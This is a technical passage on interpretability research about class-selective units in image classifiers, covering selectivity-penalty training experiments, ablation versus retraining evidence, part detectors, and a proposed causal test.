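A ResNet-18 trained normally on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. Discouraging selectivity during training (α = −1) lowered it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%. Accuracy returned to its original level when selectivity was reduced to 0.12, and fell further when selectivity dropped below about 0.10. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at α = 5. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 did not benefit from less selectivity, but it could lose nearly all of it with a drop of about 2% in accuracy.

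The penalty applied only to individual units, so selectivity might have shifted to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew. The penalty evidently reduced selectivity rather than just moving it.

A network can therefore classify images well without highly selective units. Further evidence comes from Zhou, Bau and colleagues, who retrained the upper layers of an AlexNet on top of a randomly rotated layer, which has far fewer nameable units than the original. The network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining on the original layer.

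Neither result shows that an ordinary network does not use its selective units. A network trained under a penalty can learn another solution, but one that has already learned a bed unit may depend on it, as the bedroom results show. Ablating selective units tests whether a particular network uses them, while the training experiments test only whether networks need them. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) takes the training results as a sign that studying selectivity in single units may distract from understanding networks. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that selective units explain a network's success, but it does not justify dismissing a unit whose removal severely impairs recognition of one class.

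The results apply only indirectly to part detectors. A perfect wheel detector would usually also count as class-selective. If wheels were equally prominent in two of ten classes and absent from the rest, the index would be (1 − 1/9) / (1 + 1/9) = 0.8, so the penalty would discourage a wheel detector too. But average selectivity could fall sharply while a few wheel filters remained, and Leavitt and Morcos did not look for part detectors.

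*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) tracked selectivity through training and found that it is important for learning in the early epochs, or passes through the training data. Selective units could therefore help a network learn even if they matter little once it is trained, and ablating them after training would not reveal that early role.

More recent causal tests often change the image rather than the network, as in Klotz and colleagues' 2026 study, which used edited bird photographs. Replacing the wheels in a photograph shows whether the wheel filter depends on them, but not whether the network needs the filter to recognise cars. Removing the filter tests that, but it doesn't show that the filter detects wheels, because removing a road filter could also make the network worse at recognising cars. A direct test of both would replace the wheels, record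 how much the score for "car" falls, and then restore only the wheel filter's original activations to see how much of the score returns.
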